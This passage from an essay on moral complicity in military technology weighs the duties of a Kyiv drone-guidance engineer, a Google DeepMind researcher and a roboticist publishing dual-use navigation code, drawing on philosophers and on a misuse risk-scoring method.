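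Thousands of people improve Google's Gemini model, so one person's code may make as little difference as one donation. Unlike the donors, who wanted the murder, most of Gemini's developers want a better model. On either philosopher's account, that makes them much less complicit in a wrongful airstrike than someone who joined a project to plan the strike.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. To be complicit, a person must have contributed in a way that at least might have helped cause the wrong, and the degree depends on how close the contribution is to the wrong, how reversible it is and how often it occurs. The contributor need not share the wrongdoer's purpose. According to the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, blame also depends on how bad the wrong is, whether the contributor acted voluntarily, and what the contributor knew. Secrecy about how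 a customer uses a product can therefore reduce an engineer's blame, but only until the engineer has good reason to suspect that use.

All these accounts assume that somebody has done wrong. If Ukraine's defence is just, an engineer who builds a drone that its army uses to destroy a Russian tank is contributing to a justified act. The engineer could still be complicit if the army used the drone to attack civilians.

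### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Arkin and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey disagree about whether autonomous weapons would put civilians at less risk than human soldiers do. Reliable counts of launches and civilian deaths for each kind of weapon would help settle this. The war has already provided evidence that jamming can defeat radio control on a large scale, that guidance software reaches both sides, and that human control does not protect civilians from a pilot who wants to kill them.

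Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Forge thinks that people must not provide the means to harm, but are not to blame for failing to prevent harm. Galliott thinks that people with the power to prevent harm have a duty to use it. If both knew that a drone design would save a Ukrainian village this year but reach a dictator in ten years, Galliott could still support building the drone and Forge would still object. The invasion makes it easier to see that people in that village would suffer if engineers followed Forge's view, but that does not prove him wrong.

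### A guidance engineer in Kyiv

The argument from defence applies directly to an engineer in Kyiv who writes terminal guidance for attack drones, because the customer is an army resisting an invasion. The work contributes closely to killing, but attacks on invading soldiers are not wrong if the defence is just. If the engineer has rare skills, refusing could delay something that soldiers urgently need. The war therefore gives this engineer a good reason to do the work, though it does not oblige a pacifist to do so.

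The harder decision is how much to leave to the software. Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". That may be a good prediction, but it doesn't justify using any means, because the army still has duties to civilians near a target, many of whom may be Ukrainians living under occupation. With terminal guidance, a pilot can still look for those civilians before locking on. A drone that searches for people on its own removes that check, so an engineer could reasonably refuse to build one until tests show that it endangers civilians less than a piloted drone does.

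The reason for building a weapon may also disappear. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed the Allies to study the atomic bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one. By June 1945 that fear had gone, and he and other scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited island. The US government ignored them and bombed two Japanese cities. Forge, who tells this story, suggested that weapons researchers should keep the rights to their designs and license them only until the threat has passed, though he admitted that this might be utopian. The engineer in Kyiv could more realistically press for strict export conditions now, before the company starts looking for customers abroad.

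### A researcher at Google DeepMind

The defence of Ukraine does not justify a DeepMind researcher's work on improving Gemini, because Google's best-known military customers are the United States and Israel. Rivalry with China is a better argument for the work, but the researcher has no control over which lawful uses the Pentagon chooses.

Resigning would have a tiny direct effect. Suppose 4,000 people contribute equally to the model, and one person's resignation prevents 10% of the harm from their share. The total harm then falls by 0.0025%. The effect could be much larger for one of the few people Google cannot easily replace, or for a group that acts before the company signs a contract.

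The researcher may still have a good reason to leave. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a man who objects to chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If George refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job and make more progress. Williams thought George's deepest commitments still gave him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill grants this, but adds that the reason no longer holds if the commitment is based on a mistake. For example, someone whose real aim is to reduce harm might achieve more by staying.

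A researcher who stays for that reason should be able to name a decision they can influence. For example, Google's ethics review led the company to leave a drone swarm contest. But someone who only improves Gemini's general reasoning may never have a say in such a decision, and cannot assume that a commander's approval will prevent mistakes.

### A university roboticist who publishes open code

Suppose a university roboticist has written software that lets a drone navigate by camera when satellite signals fail. The software could guide both rescue and attack drones. Two biology preprint servers screen papers for biosecurity risks, but Righetti and Boulanin found no comparable system in robotics, so the roboticist has to judge the danger alone.

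Righetti and Boulanin suggest scoring the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm from 1 to 3, then multiplying the two. A theoretical paper about the navigation method might score 1 for likelihood and 2 for severity, giving 2, a low risk. A tested package with clear instructions might score 3 for likelihood and the same 2 for severity, giving 6, a high risk, even though the underlying idea is identical. The scores are matters of judgement, so Righetti and Boulanin recommend consulting people with different views.

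The argument from defence cannot justify publishing the package openly, because Russian engineers could download it as easily as Ukrainian ones. If the roboticist wants to help Ukraine, sharing the code privately with a trusted Ukrainian partner would be better. Otherwise the roboticist could publish the paper first, release the software in stages, or leave out the features most useful in an attack. A licence that forbids military use would be less effective, since an army can ignore it.

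Righetti and Boulanin oppose closing research indiscriminately, because open code lets other scientists check results and build on them. Withholding this package would hurt students more than armies if similar ones are already public. But if it is the first that works reliably, even a delay of a few months could matter in a war where both sides constantly change their drones. The roboticist has to decide before uploading it, because nobody can recall code that other people have copied.
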